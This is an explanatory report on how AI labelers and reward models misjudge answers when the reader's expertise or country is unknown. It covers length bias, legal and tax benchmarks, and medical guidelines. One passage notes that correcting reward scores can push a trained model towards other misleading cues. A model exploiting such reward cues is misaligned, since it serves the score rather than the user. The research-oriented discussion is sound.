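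An AI labeler's measured length bias depends on whose labels count as correct. Suppose beginners prefer the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs, while experts prefer it in 40 of those 80 and in none of the other 20. A labeler that always agrees with the beginners has no length bias when scored against their labels. Scored against the experts' labels, the same choices are right in all 40 pairs where experts prefer the longer answer but in only 20 of the 60 where they prefer the shorter one, which is a length bias of 67 percentage points.

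Length-controlled scoring tries to estimate which model a judge would prefer if both models wrote answers of equal length. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common version, a logistic regression with terms for ability, length and prompt difficulty. In simplified form, the probability q that the judge prefers model m to a baseline model b is:

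$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\tanh(\Delta) + \delta_x$$

The term θ_m − θ_b represents the difference in ability, Δ is the length difference on a standardised scale, φ is the strength of the length effect, and δ_x adjusts for the difficulty of prompt x. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less once an answer is much longer. After fitting the model to the judge's choices, the developer sets the length term to zero and recalculates q.

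For example, suppose the ability difference is 0.2, the length term adds 0.6, and the difficulty term is zero. The log-odds are 0.8, so model m wins 69% of comparisons. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.2 and m wins 55%, so most of its apparent lead came from its longer answers.

Correcting for answer length can noticeably change a model's score. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), one model's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2, a test of chatbot answers, fell from 20.40 to 17.30 after length control, even though the answers and the judge's decisions were the same in both calculations.

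Developers can also correct the reward scores used in training, but this is riskier because the language model will adapt to the new scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content, and that fixing one bias can push training towards other misleading cues. A correction may also fail to reduce the bias it targets. In one reward model in *One Bias After Another* (2026), the correlation between length and score rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after correction, even though the reward model's training had already aimed to remove length bias.

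A single correction for answer length can't fit both beginners and experts, even if it is exactly right on average. In the earlier stack-trace figures, 80% of beginners and 40% of experts preferred the longer, step-by-step answer. With equal numbers of each, a reward model trained on all the labels predicts 60%, which is 20 points too low for beginners and 20 points too high for experts. If a developer treats the whole preference for length as bias and removes it, the prediction becomes 50%. The error then falls to 10 points for experts but rises to 30 for beginners.

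| Prediction for the step-by-step answer | Error for beginners | Error for experienced programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, without correction | 20 points too low | 20 points too high |
| 50%, after removing the length effect | 30 points too low | 10 points too high |

The correction has therefore moved the scores towards the experts' preferences. A larger correction would move them further, and no single value of φ can predict both groups' preferences correctly. A developer who has recorded people's expertise can estimate a separate length effect for each group, but each estimate would still combine a useful preference for explanation with a habit of rewarding length itself.

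A padded answer can help separate a preference for length from a preference for explanation. A developer adds repetition and pleasantries to a two-line fix until it is as long as a ten-step answer to the same question. A labeler who prefers the padded version to the plain fix is probably rewarding length itself. If beginners reject the padded version but choose the ten-step answer, they want the explanation, and a length penalty would work against them.

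### The stack trace judged by three people

An experienced programmer who knows what `get` does will probably choose the two-line fix. They don't need the ten steps, which come before the fix in the long answer. If the long answer started with the two lines, the choice would be harder to predict, because the programmer could stop reading there.

A novice who wants to understand the crash will probably choose the ten-step explanation. But if the steps are hard to follow, or an assignment is due in five minutes, the novice may prefer the two-line fix. Even then, the novice needs to know that the lines go before the return statement. A third answer with the fix, its location and one sentence about `None` might beat both, but comparing only the first two answers won't show this.

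A labeler who knows nothing about the reader can confirm that both answers fix the crash, but has to guess how much the asker knows. The question is weak evidence, because beginners and experts can paste the same error message. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had GPT-4o judge the asker's expertise five times from the same query. On questions from one broad academic test, agreement between attempts was only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model answered "unknown" 28% of the time.

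A majority vote raised this agreement to 0.85, but the queries were exam questions with no real user behind them, so the experiment measured whether the guesses were consistent, not whether they were correct. Park and colleagues estimated real users' expertise fairly well, with an average error of 0.4 levels on a five-level scale. Their method used ten earlier questions with that user's own expertise ratings and a record of how the user typed. A labeler comparing two answers to an isolated prompt normally has none of this information.

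An AI labeler will choose the ten-step answer if it rates answers for a beginner or favours longer ones, and the two-line answer if it rates them for a professional or has instructions to penalize length.

To find out which reason explains the choice, a developer can run the comparison three times: once with no description of the reader, once saying that the reader is new to Python, and once saying that the reader uses Python every day. The developer should also repeat each run with the answers in the opposite order. If the labeler chooses the ten steps for the beginner and the two lines for the daily user, its choice when no reader is described shows which reader it assumes by default. If it chooses the ten steps every time, the padded version can help show whether it is responding to the explanation or only to the length.

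## Checking legal, tax and financial questions for a missing jurisdiction

When a legal question omits the jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or region whose rules apply, a labeler may assume the wrong one and choose an answer that can be false for the person who asked. Misjudging how much Python someone knows has a different effect, since the chosen answer may be tedious or hard to follow but the fix still works.

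### One purchase under three legal systems

Suppose a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership and someone asks whether the purchase is binding. Answer A is that it isn't binding unless a parent or guardian approves it. Answer B is that it is binding unless the teenager cancels it. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this purchase to show how the same facts can lead to different legal conclusions.

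| Law | Effect on the contract | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| China | Its validity may depend on the guardian's ratification | A |
| California | The minor may be able to void it | B |
| Germany | It may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards | A |

As with the drinking age, labelers who assume different places can disagree even though each is right about the law in the place they assume. Labelers from Shanghai and Berlin would agree on A and might never notice that the answer depends on the place.

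Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, CrossLex, from 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue, they created seven sets of facts that name no country, then paired each set with the correct conclusions and legal sources for China, California and Germany. A language model generated the questions and the wrong options. Three other models had to agree on each answer and its sources before two legally trained reviewers checked it.

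The 6,149 questions come in three kinds. Some name one place and ask for the conclusion that applies there. Others ask for the correct combination of conclusions for all three places. The hardest give the model a pool of conclusions and ask it to match each place with the correct one. This table gives the percentage of correct answers and a citation score, which falls when a model omits a relevant legal source or cites a wrong one.

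| Model | One named place | Correct combination | Matching each place | Citation score, one named place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 |

Large models were almost always right when the question named the place. Their scores are probably too high, because the benchmark excludes questions on which the three checking models disagreed. Small models' accuracy varied more from place to place. Qwen3-8B answered 95% of the Chinese questions and 90% of the Californian ones correctly, but only 57% of the German ones. A developer who used a model like this as a cheap labeler would get much noisier labels for German law.

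Yang and colleagues interpret the low matching scores as a "binding gap", in which models recognise plausible conclusions but match them to the wrong legal system. Some of the drops may have another cause. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were two of the three models that had to agree on every item, yet their successors failed most of the matching questions. GPT-5.6 matched each individual jurisdiction correctly on 47–51% of items and all three on 44%. If those percentages cover the same items, it got all three wrong at least 42% of the time, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than confusion between two countries' laws. Llama's errors look more like confusion between legal systems, since it matched California correctly 78% of the time and China only 42%.

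The citation scores matter more for checking labels. A model can reach the right conclusion and still cite the wrong statute, so a developer can't treat its citations as proof that it applied the right country's law. Giving models retrieved legal texts produced only limited gains on a measure that required both a correct answer and correct sources.

We can't use CrossLex to estimate how often the law changes which answer is better in ordinary use. Its issues were selected because they could be compared across all three systems, and some of its sets of facts were designed to produce different outcomes.

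### Which country models assume

A model that can state all three laws correctly still has to pick one when the prompt doesn't name a place. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, studied that choice using 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and wrote each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

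Seven models, four developed in the United States and three in China, answered the prompts under three conditions. The conditions differed in the system prompt, which is an instruction that a model receives before the user's message. One added no instruction, another told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and the third told it to give only one answer. This produced 60 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 answers.

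A bilingual annotator read every answer without knowing which model had written it and recorded which country's framework it mainly used. An answer about the US tax agency, the IRS, counted as American even if it never named the country. A second person independently coded 150 of the answers and agreed on 83% of them. Pooling the seven models gives these results:

| System prompt | English: US framework | English: general or comparing places | Chinese: Chinese framework | Chinese: general or comparing places |
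|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 72% | 51% | 48% |
| Helpful assistant | 25% | 73% | 45% | 53% |
| Only one answer | 75% | 9% | 53% | 43% |

Models usually answered the English prompts by comparing several countries or staying general, unless they were told to give only one answer. With that instruction, they used a US framework for 74.5% of English prompts and a Chinese framework for 53.3% of Chinese prompts. Another 16% of the English answers used a single jurisdiction other than the US or China. The instruction tripled the share of English answers that used a US framework but barely changed the share of Chinese answers that used a Chinese one, because many Chinese answers stayed general.

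The developer's country mattered less than the language of the prompt. When models had to give one answer in English, those developed in China used a US framework 81% of the time, and those developed in the United States did so 70% of the time. Under all three system prompts, all seven models used a Chinese framework more often in Chinese and a US framework more often in English. Choosing a labeler from a company outside the United States may therefore do little to avoid an American default.

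The gaps are large, but their size is uncertain because the sample included few models. With no added instruction, the US-developed models used a Chinese framework 42.5 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English (95% interval: 17 to 65 points). The intervals for all the other language gaps were also above zero, and removing any one model or topic area did not change the direction.

Wang and Suresh's experiment couldn't separate the effects of training data, human feedback, translated wording and hidden instructions that companies may add for users in particular places, so they don't claim that language alone caused the difference. They suggest, only as a possible explanation, that English web text about taxes or unions often concerns American institutions. They also didn't measure whether people noticed or acted on advice for the wrong country, and real users often write more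 than a short phrase.

The prompts contained some hints about the jurisdiction. The Chinese versions used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one included the name of a review procedure in mainland Chinese law. Two of the English prompts used the American spelling "labor". Some apparent default assumptions may therefore have been reasonable inferences from the text.

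The one-answer condition is closest to labeling, because a labeler comparing two answers usually has to pick one. But these models were writing answers, and a model might be more careful when it sees two answers that name different countries.

### Accuracy varies between places

If the prompt names the place, a model doesn't have to guess it, but the model still may not be equally accurate everywhere. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) removed local details from 100 legal problems taken from Reddit posts, covering housing, employment, family law, and crime and traffic. They then asked three models from late 2024 to answer each problem for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and to cite and summarise a law supporting the answer. They asked each question ten times and evaluated the most frequent response.

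Two lawyers looked up the cited laws and compared them with the models' summaries. A major error meant the summary was wrong in most essential respects, while a minor one could be as small as citing the wrong subsection.

| Place | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The models invented a whole law in only 0.5% of responses. Most errors were false summaries of real laws or references to provisions those laws don't contain. These errors are harder to catch because a labeler who searches for the law's name will find it.

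Error rates also varied within Australia. The models cited the Fair Work Act, a national employment law, 33 times and made errors in 39% of those responses. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and were wrong every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that models may learn less about the laws of smaller jurisdictions because fewer web pages discuss them, but they didn't test this.

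These models are now two years old, and the near-perfect CrossLex scores suggest that newer ones have much better legal knowledge. But CrossLex gave models a set of conclusions to choose from, whereas Curran and colleagues asked models to find and describe the law themselves. The low CrossLex citation scores suggest that some of the problem remains.

### What carries over in tax and personal finance

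Financial questions often combine arithmetic that works everywhere with rules that apply in one country. At 5% interest compounded once a year, 1,000 units of any currency grow to 1,629 in ten years. But the amount a saver keeps can depend on where they live. If they pay 20% tax on each year's interest, their money grows at 4% a year and reaches only 1,480.

| Question | What carries over | What depends on the country |
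|---|---|---|
| How does compound interest work? | The formula | Tax on the interest |
| Is my money safe if my bank fails? | The idea of deposit insurance | Who provides it and up to what limit |
| How should I save for retirement? | The effects of fees, time and diversification | Account types, contribution limits, tax relief and withdrawal ages |
| Can I deduct my mortgage interest? | What a deduction is | Whether this one exists and who qualifies |

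Deposit insurance shows how a small factual difference can reverse a label. The United States generally insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, while European Union countries guarantee €100,000. If someone has 200,000 in one account, an answer saying that all of it is protected would be right for an American bank and wrong for a French one.

Questions that depend on such details seem to be common. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 6,304 people in the United States and India. About half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users discussed financial services at least once in three months. Around 40% of these conversations involved looking up a specific fact, such as the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. Only 11% in the United States and 16% in India involved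 learning a concept, such as how compound interest works. The study didn't count how many questions left out the country, but specific facts are more likely than general concepts to depend on it.

Developers can find some answers that assume the wrong country by searching for institutions and rules specific to that country. A grading rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of answers to information-seeking questions, penalises answers that present American deposit insurance, the IRS or at-will employment as the norm when nothing in the question indicates the United States. An answer avoids the penalty if it prominently states that the information is specific to the United States or prompts the user to check local rules. The rubric covers only American defaults, so a developer would need similar lists for other countries.

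Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report in the business magazine *CanadianSME* about accountants correcting AI-generated guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. The report shows that the mistake reaches real clients, but not how often.

A cue such as "ISA" identifies the country but doesn't ensure a correct answer. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, written for the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a September 2025 test in which six AI tools received 40 common questions from a UK location. One question was how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", although the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake. Their error was about British rules, not about which country the question concerned. The tools also often missed differences in the rules between parts of the United Kingdom, so even the correct country can be too broad a jurisdiction.

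German tax exams are a harder test of knowledge within one country. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) assembled 115 university exam questions and divided each reference solution into legal statements worth a set number of points. The best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, earned 39% of the points. SteuerLLM, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on German tax material, earned 28%, and a general model two and a half times its size earned 19%. Average student marks ranged from 54% to 63% across the six areas of tax law.

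The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. There was also no equivalent exam from another country, so we can't tell from the results whether German tax law is harder for models than American tax law. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese tax practice, tested 19 general models. The Chinese ones did better on tasks involving Chinese tax terms and policies, which suggests that training background may matter.

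The German exams also show that experts can disagree even when they know which law applies. Three people with tax-law backgrounds independently graded the same 20 statements and gave identical scores to only three of the statements. Their reliability score was 0.37, where 1 means perfect consistency. Wind and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of awarding partial credit. Twenty statements are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer shouldn't expect specifying the jurisdiction to remove all disagreement about a tax answer.

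### When two financial frameworks are both valid

A person's country may not determine which financial rules they want to follow. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in Riyadh who asks about late loan payments. Under a widely used set of Islamic finance standards, the borrower pays a penalty to charity and the debt doesn't compound. Under the US rule for consumer credit, the lender can charge a late fee and interest. But someone in Riyadh may have a conventional loan, and someone in London may want an Islamic one.

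The researchers wrote 304 questions, each with a correct Islamic answer, a correct Western answer and a wrong version of each. They tested 12 models in English and Arabic, with and without short cues about the user. In English, cues that placed the user in a country with the strongest Islamic-banking mandates raised the share of Islamic choices by 22 percentage points on average. Saying "I want a Shariah-compliant option" raised it by 66 points. The models were right to respond more strongly to the request, because it is a much better guide to what the user wants.

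A model can choose the right framework and still choose the wrong rule. With the strongest cue, large open-weight models chose an Islamic answer 97% of the time, but 57–66% of those answers were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two Islamic options. The wrong options used convincing terminology and contained mistakes an expert would notice, so error rates in everyday use may be lower. The most advanced models in the study didn't lose accuracy in the same way.

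An AI labeler with the same weakness could prefer an answer because it mentions Islamic contracts, even if it describes them incorrectly. A developer should therefore check separately whether the labeler chose the framework the user wanted and whether the answer states that framework's rules correctly.

Some questions needed no such choice because the Islamic and Western answers led to the same economic outcome under different names. The researchers dropped 78 of their 430 candidate questions (18%) for this reason. A label for one of those questions could be valid for both groups even though the two answers look different.

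### The country-swap check

A developer can check a label for a missing jurisdiction by listing the rules each answer relies on, changing the country, and seeing whether the ranking of the two answers flips. The same method works for other official rules, including national medical guidelines.

The developer should first search the prompt for clues to the jurisdiction, such as a named law, a tax form or a local type of account. A currency symbol is weaker evidence, because several countries use dollars. If the jurisdiction is clear, the developer can check both answers against its law. Otherwise, the developer needs to check them against the laws of several plausible jurisdictions.

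Only some claims in an answer need this check. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) focuses on "consequential" claims, those whose truth could change what the user does, such as claims about deadlines, rights, remedies and eligibility rules. For each one, the developer should record the source and check whether it applies in the chosen jurisdiction, is still in force and supports the exact claim.

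In the membership example, both answers rely on the rule that a 16-year-old's contract may not be fully binding, which holds in Germany, California and China. They differ over who can decide whether the contract stands. Moving from Germany to California changes who can decide and reverses the ranking, but moving from Germany to China does neither. A developer who tried only Germany and China would wrongly conclude that the label was safe to use everywhere. The places tested should therefore include legal systems that are likely to differ, as well as different states or regions within one country.

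| Result of the swap | What the developer can do with the label |
|---|---|
| The same answer wins in every place tested | Use it for those places |
| The winner changes | Store the jurisdiction with the label |
| Both answers are wrong in the new place | Don't use the label there |

Even a correct swap can miss other facts that matter. Taranukhin and Shwartz describe someone who loses a federal civil case in the United States and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. Changing the opponent from a private company to the Department of Veterans Affairs changes the correct answer, even though the country stays the same. The date can also change the answer if the law has been amended.

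*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that, in cross-border disputes, which court can hear a case is a separate question from which country's law governs it. A court in one country may have to apply another country's law, so the user's address alone may not determine which rules to test.

Some prompts leave out so much that a labeler should doubt any specific answer. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. An answer of "generally 30 days" has no legal basis without a location, and a flat refusal is safe but unhelpful. Their preferred answer explains the usual steps for requesting repairs and asks where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord. Whether labelers should favour asking for these details over giving an answer that says where it applies is a separate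 decision.

Using an AI labeler to do the swaps can create many false alarms. Suppose it picks the correct winner 90% of the time in each of two countries, with independent errors, and the true winner changes between them on 10% of prompts. It will report a flip on 82% of the prompts that really change and 18% of those that don't. In 1,000 prompts, it would report 82 real flips and 162 false ones, so about two-thirds of the reported flips would be mistakes.

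Someone with legal knowledge should therefore check the reported flips, and a sample of the prompts on which the labeler reported no change, against the law. Repeating each comparison can help them decide which to check first. In *Place Matters*, responses that models repeated more often across ten attempts tended to contain fewer errors, though repetition won't reveal a mistake that recurs every time.

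## Checking medical questions for national guidelines and local practice

When a developer applies the country-swap check, more of each answer stays true in medicine than in law. Statins lower cholesterol the same way in Chicago and in Leeds, but whether a particular patient should take one can depend on which city she lives in.

### One patient, two guidelines

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and few other risk factors. Her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 4.5% according to QRISK3, a British calculator. US guidelines recommend a moderate-intensity statin for adults aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their calculated risk. NICE, which writes guidelines for Britain's National Health Service, recommends routinely offering one only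 when the ten-year risk is 10% or more. "Start a statin" is therefore the better answer in Chicago but not in Leeds.

The two guidelines could differ even if the experts behind them agreed on every fact. If a statin cuts the risk of cardiovascular disease by a quarter, treating 1,000 people like this patient for ten years would prevent about 11 cases, compared with 25 among people whose risk is 10%. Whether preventing 11 cases justifies giving 1,000 people a daily pill is a judgment about costs, side effects and what patients will tolerate.

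Many patients would get the same advice in both countries. A 60-year-old with diabetes and a 20% risk qualifies for a statin under either rule, so a developer who tested the country swap only on that patient would miss the difference. The check has to include a patient who would get different advice in each country.

Recommendations also change over time. In 2025, a US guideline lowered the ten-year risk at which doctors should prescribe drugs for mildly raised blood pressure from 10% to 7.5%, and switched to a new risk calculator. A 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4% would previously have received only lifestyle advice and now qualifies for medication. A label based on a guideline should therefore include the guideline's year as well as its country.

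The table sorts medical claims by how a change of country affects them. Its examples come from Bergamaschi and colleagues, *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), and *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a medical test adapted for Japan.

| Type of claim | Effect of changing the country | Example |
|---|---|---|
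| How a drug acts | None | How statins lower cholesterol |
| Drug names and units | Different words for the same thing | Acetaminophen in the US, paracetamol in the UK |
| Treatment thresholds | The advice can reverse | Statins in type 2 diabetes |
| Screening and risk tools | A different test or calculation | For osteoporosis, a tool with about 10 variables in the US and one with more than 50 in German-speaking countries |
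| Choice of drug | A different prescription | One type of heparin, a blood thinner, replaces another in Japan |
| Services | Different contacts and costs | 119 is the ambulance number in Japan |

### Local words with American criteria

Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, built a large test from such differences. They used BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors with a US edition and an international edition that draws on British, European and other guidelines as well as American ones. A Gemini model compared 82 pairs of articles and extracted recommendations that would lead a doctor to act differently. It then turned these into 731 pairs of patient scenarios, each with one version set in the United States and one set elsewhere, such as the United Kingdom.

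Seven Gemini models wrote a diagnosis and management plan for each version. The prompt always stated the country. The table shows how often the plans followed the recommendation for that place, averaged over the models. The first two rows are calculated from the averages and changes the paper reports.

| What the model received | US version | International version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and country | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
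| Web search results as well | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| The matching guideline article instead | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

All seven models did better on the US versions than on the international ones. Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points, and the matching article raised it by 18.9. Even with that article, 23% of international plans did not follow it. Giving a model the other region's article lowered its score below the starting level.

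Naming the place was almost always enough for large models in the multiple-choice legal tests, but not here, where the models had to produce the recommendation themselves.

The wording of the international answers could hide the problem. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models might refer to NHS services, a 999 ambulance or Hartmann's solution, the British name for a common intravenous fluid, while still applying criteria more typical of the US. They don't report how often this happened. One plausible explanation is that the word "London" is enough to prompt British vocabulary, while applying the right threshold depends on the model having learned the specific number for that condition.

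British vocabulary could easily mislead a labeler who looks for signs that an answer suits a British patient. To check for this, a developer can write two answers for a patient in Leeds, one with NICE's threshold in American vocabulary and one with the US threshold in British vocabulary. A labeler who prefers the second is responding to the wording and missing the medical error.

The grades deserve some caution because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the seven models tested, also graded the plans. It was given the correct recommendation for each place and used a four-point scale from "adherent" to "major deviation". The researchers calibrated its instructions against doctors' ratings of 200 AI-written plans, and it then gave exactly the same rating as the doctors on 178 of those plans (89%).

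That figure overstates how well the grader performed. The doctors had rated 158 of the 200 plans adherent, so a grader that gave every plan the top rating would have matched them 79% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement is a kappa of about 0.67, which is good but far from perfect. The doctors had also seen the grader's initial ratings before giving their own, and the same plans were used for both calibration and testing.

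All 200 calibration plans were for US scenarios, and no doctors checked the grades on the regional pairs. A grader biased towards American practice could have exaggerated the 11-point gap. Such a bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since giving models the right article halved it under the same grader.

The gap also doesn't measure how often ordinary medical answers go wrong outside the United States, because every scenario targeted a known difference. Both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy countries' health systems. The gap could be wider where clinics lack the recommended tests and drugs.

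Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a related weakness in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international bodies, and wrote a conversation around each recommendation. Eight models released by August 2025 recognised 71–90% of the recommendations when a conversation contained them. When the models had to give the next piece of advice themselves, they followed the guideline only 22–63% of the time.

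The same models could name the guideline behind a recommendation in 4–30% of cases. An AI labeler may therefore recognise advice as standard practice but fail to identify whose standard it is, so its citations need checking, as they do in law.

### Rubrics that mark local advice as wrong

The main evidence that rubrics penalise advice suited to another country concerns HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. A group of 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, and *Medmarks* (2026) lists adapting answers to local resources and diseases as one of HealthBench's themes. If HealthBench's criteria still favour one country, rubrics written by a less international group probably do too.

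*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives women in an underserved Mumbai community information about sexual and reproductive health. The study selected 330 single-message questions on those subjects, and the chatbot answered 244. HealthBench's automated grader gave the answers consistently low scores, although local health workers had rated several of them highly. Two reviewers then looked for the reasons.

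| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the rubric asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No law against it in India, with tips on privacy | US legal protections and how laws vary between countries |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla | Fish listed in US guidance |
| What does it cost to fit an IUD, a contraceptive coil? | Free in government hospitals, with local prices elsewhere | US insurance cover and a price in dollars |
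| My period is two weeks late. Is this normal? | Common causes, and a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | An explicit recommendation to test if sexually active |

None of these four questions named a country, so the chatbot's answers and the rubric were each based on a default country. Myna Bolo's default was reasonable because its developers knew who its users were. But a general chatbot that gave only Indian law to a reader whose country was unknown would make the same kind of mistake as one that gave only American law. The explanation of how breastfeeding laws vary, required by the rubric, would help that reader, but the required price in dollars would not.

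The late-period question is different because both versions give almost the same medical advice. Dey and colleagues explain that the phrase "if there's a chance" avoids presuming that an unmarried woman is sexually active, which is a sensitive subject in India. A rubric could accept both phrasings as long as a woman who might be pregnant would know from the answer to take a test.

This study shows how the errors arise but doesn't report how many of the 244 scores were unfair. The two reviewers were co-authors, and the charity that built the chatbot was a partner in the research. Some low scores were unrelated to country, since many criteria required long explanations that these users would not have wanted.

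In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), a language model classified 82.1% of HealthBench's conversations as usable in Japan unchanged, but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria. The model appears to have classified each conversation's criteria as a whole set, because the counts add up to 5,000, the number of conversations. A typical set has 11 criteria, so if each had an 8% chance of needing a change, about 60% of sets would contain at least one that did. The topics seem to transfer better than the standards for a good answer, but most individual criteria may be usable unchanged.

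*JHealthBench-L* is stronger evidence because Japanese doctors revised the AI-drafted adaptations of 79 HealthBench patient conversations and their criteria. The researchers had 18 models answer the conversations and compared scores under the adapted rubrics with scores under a plain machine translation. Pass-or-fail verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria. Grading the same answers twice changed 7.3% of verdicts, so the revisions changed roughly one more verdict in ten. Some revisions fixed unclear wording or other faults in the original rubric, so the effect of country alone is probably smaller.

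The models' overall ranking barely changed between the two versions. Kendall's tau was 0.817, which corresponds to about 14 of the 153 possible pairs of models changing places. Someone using the test to pick the best model could reasonably ignore the difference, but a developer training a reward model on the verdicts can't, because the reward model learns from each verdict, including those that penalise correct Japanese advice.

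Repairing a rubric takes more than replacing foreign terms one by one. In a question about cough syrup, if the doctors had only substituted the name of a Japanese product, the criterion would have penalised an accurate statement about that product's ingredients, so they also had to change the criterion's logic.

### Should the answer be the same in every language?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language. Bui and colleagues call the two positions consistency and adaptation. Most multilingual medical tests are based on consistency. Their makers translate the questions, keep the original answers and count any difference between languages as an error.

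There are good reasons to want consistent medical answers across languages and cultural contexts. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which two language models underestimated the severity of depression when prompted in Chinese rather than English. No national guideline would justify that difference. In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) stayed within one language and added cultural details, such as Ramadan fasting, to medical questions. A clinician had verified that the correct answers stayed the same, but the models' accuracy fell.

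Supporters of adaptation point to differences like those in the statin guidelines, and some add that people in different cultures understand illness differently. Much of this is compatible with consistency, because the same symptoms can warrant the same diagnosis everywhere but different first prescriptions in different countries. According to Bui and colleagues, no existing benchmark separates questions that should have one answer from those that may have several.

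The language of a question is also a poor guide to which guideline applies. A question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. Spanish and English speakers in Chicago both need advice that works in the US health system. Adapting recommendations to the place of care while keeping the medical facts the same avoids the main weakness of both positions.

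Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers to medical questions should rest only on current scientific knowledge, regardless of language, or reflect medical practice in the culture to which the language belongs. In each country, at least 75% of anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the culture. Medical professionals and researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models, were divided.

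The researchers then put the same question to 11 language models, telling each one to answer as a professional from a particular field and country. The table compares the medical professionals with models given medical personas and prompted in English. The models' percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of 220 answers per country.

| Share choosing adaptation | United States | Spain | Germany |
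|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 57% | 47% | 35% |
| Models with a medical persona | 4% | 19% | 19% |

The difference between the US and German professionals was statistically significant, but the groups had only 53 and 60 people, and the 95% interval for the 22-point gap runs from roughly 4 to 40 points. Bui and colleagues suggest that American medical staff may be more aware of cultural differences in care, citing their finding that US medical publications carried cultural subject terms more often than Spanish or German ones.

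The models did not reproduce this pattern. Their answers heavily favoured consistency, and did so even more with the American persona, the opposite of what the survey found. Prompts in German shifted the answers somewhat towards adaptation, although German staff were the least open to it. A developer therefore can't replace a panel of German and American clinicians with one model told to play both.

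The survey doesn't show which answers patients should get. Its wording tied adaptation to language, so respondents who wanted advice to follow the patient's country, whatever the patient's language, had no good option. Of the 44 people who left a relevant comment, 13 wanted to keep the medical content the same and adapt how it is communicated, and eight objected that language and culture aren't the same. Bui and colleagues also found no study that tested whether consistency or adaptation leads to better patient outcomes.

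### When adaptation excuses poor care

Seven of the 44 commenters warned that adaptation could introduce harmful bias, and Bui and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their findings to justify medically harmful answers. One of Myna Bolo's answers shows why this concern is serious. A 28-year-old woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she felt depressed, cried every day and couldn't sleep well, and asked for medicines, "maybe herbal", and home remedies. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor.

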